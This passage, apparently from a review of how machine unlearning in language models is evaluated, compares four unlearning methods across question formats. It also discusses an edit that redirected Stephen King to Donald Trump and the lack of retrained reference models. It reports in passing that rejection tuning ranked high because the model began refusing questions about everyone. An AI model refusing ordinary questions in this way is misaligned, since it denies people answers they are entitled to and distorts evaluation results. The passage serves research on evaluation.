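By the first number alone, rejection tuning did best on simple questions and DPO came second, but both did worse than gradient ascent and NPO on fill-in-the-blank questions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training format, since rejection tuning and DPO used questions and answers while gradient ascent and NPO used running text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the format, because no method was trained on both formats. The order also depends on the model. On multiple-choice questions, rejection tuning and DPO did better than the other two methods with Mistral, another language model, and worse with Llama 3.

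Subtracting the second number from the first removes much of this change in ranking. For Llama 3, the order is then NPO, gradient ascent, DPO and rejection tuning in all four formats. For Mistral, NPO and gradient ascent sometimes swap places, but DPO is always third and rejection tuning always last. Rejection tuning came first on simple questions largely because the model had started refusing questions about everyone. The format still strongly affects how much each method makes the model forget, and no method makes it forget much on multiple choice.

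*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which tests 12 methods, also finds that multiple-choice questions understate the damage some methods do to a model's written answers.

Ye and colleagues propose changing one layer so that the model's internal representation of one person turns into that of another, which avoids training on any particular wording. After they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, Llama 3 placed King's childhood home in Queens. Averaged over the benchmark, the method lowered the probability of correct answers by 71% on simple questions and 25% on multiple choice, and by at most 8% for people whose facts were meant to be kept. The method suppresses the facts well, but a model that had never been trained on text about King would not be expected to give him Trump's biography.

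### No reference and no list of siblings

These studies can't establish how much a model ought to forget. *RUBY* (2025) explains that comparison with a retrained language model is usually impractical because retraining is expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and researchers often can't trace a behaviour to particular examples. When the authors to be forgotten are invented, researchers can train a model that never saw them. *Opt-Out* (2024), which removes knowledge about whole entities, calls comparison with a retrained model impossible in its own experiments and even more so in real applications.

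Most of the scores therefore treat lower accuracy on the target as better. For a privacy request, a ranking based on these scores could place methods that over-forget higher without anyone being able to tell.

The siblings are also harder to identify. CIFAR-100 lists the four classes that share a superclass with "boy", but no list shows everything that CLIP or a language model has learned about similar things. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* notes that when someone asks for a public figure to be removed, it is unclear whether the request also covers that person's actions and the events around them. *RWKU* uses 11,379 questions about neighbouring knowledge, but these detect only the damage that its designers thought to look for. In the CLIP study, testing only the other monkeys would have ranked fine-tuning first and missed its losses on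 food.
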